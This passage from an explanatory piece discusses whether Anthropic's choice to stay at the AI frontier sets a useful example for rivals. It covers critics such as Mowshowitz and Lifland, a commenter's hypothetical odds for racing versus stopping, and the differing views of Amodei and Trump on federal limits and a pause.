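Embedded evaluators seem to fit this account, since OpenAI announced them a month after Anthropic did. But a White House accord with the industry called for similar steps, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. The account fits the training delays less well, because OpenAI's two halts came before Anthropic's delay and were reactions to OpenAI's own incidents.

Amodei concedes that leading gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic pushes others to race if it races towards superintelligence, and that it could set a good example from second place. Mowshowitz also considers the company's record of costly choices mixed.

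A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used numbers to argue for staying in the race. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, staying in gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, compared with 60% if it stops alone. But if Anthropic's presence makes every developer hurry, and hurrying lowers each one's chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points, the advantage disappears. Nobody has measured any of these figures, and Anthropic's leaders have an obvious interest in believing the ones that favour staying in.

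Besides relying on example, Amodei wants federal legislation that would bind every American developer, including mandatory testing and a limit on how quickly AI can be used to improve AI. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Lifland thinks that even a domestic slowdown would fall short, because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.
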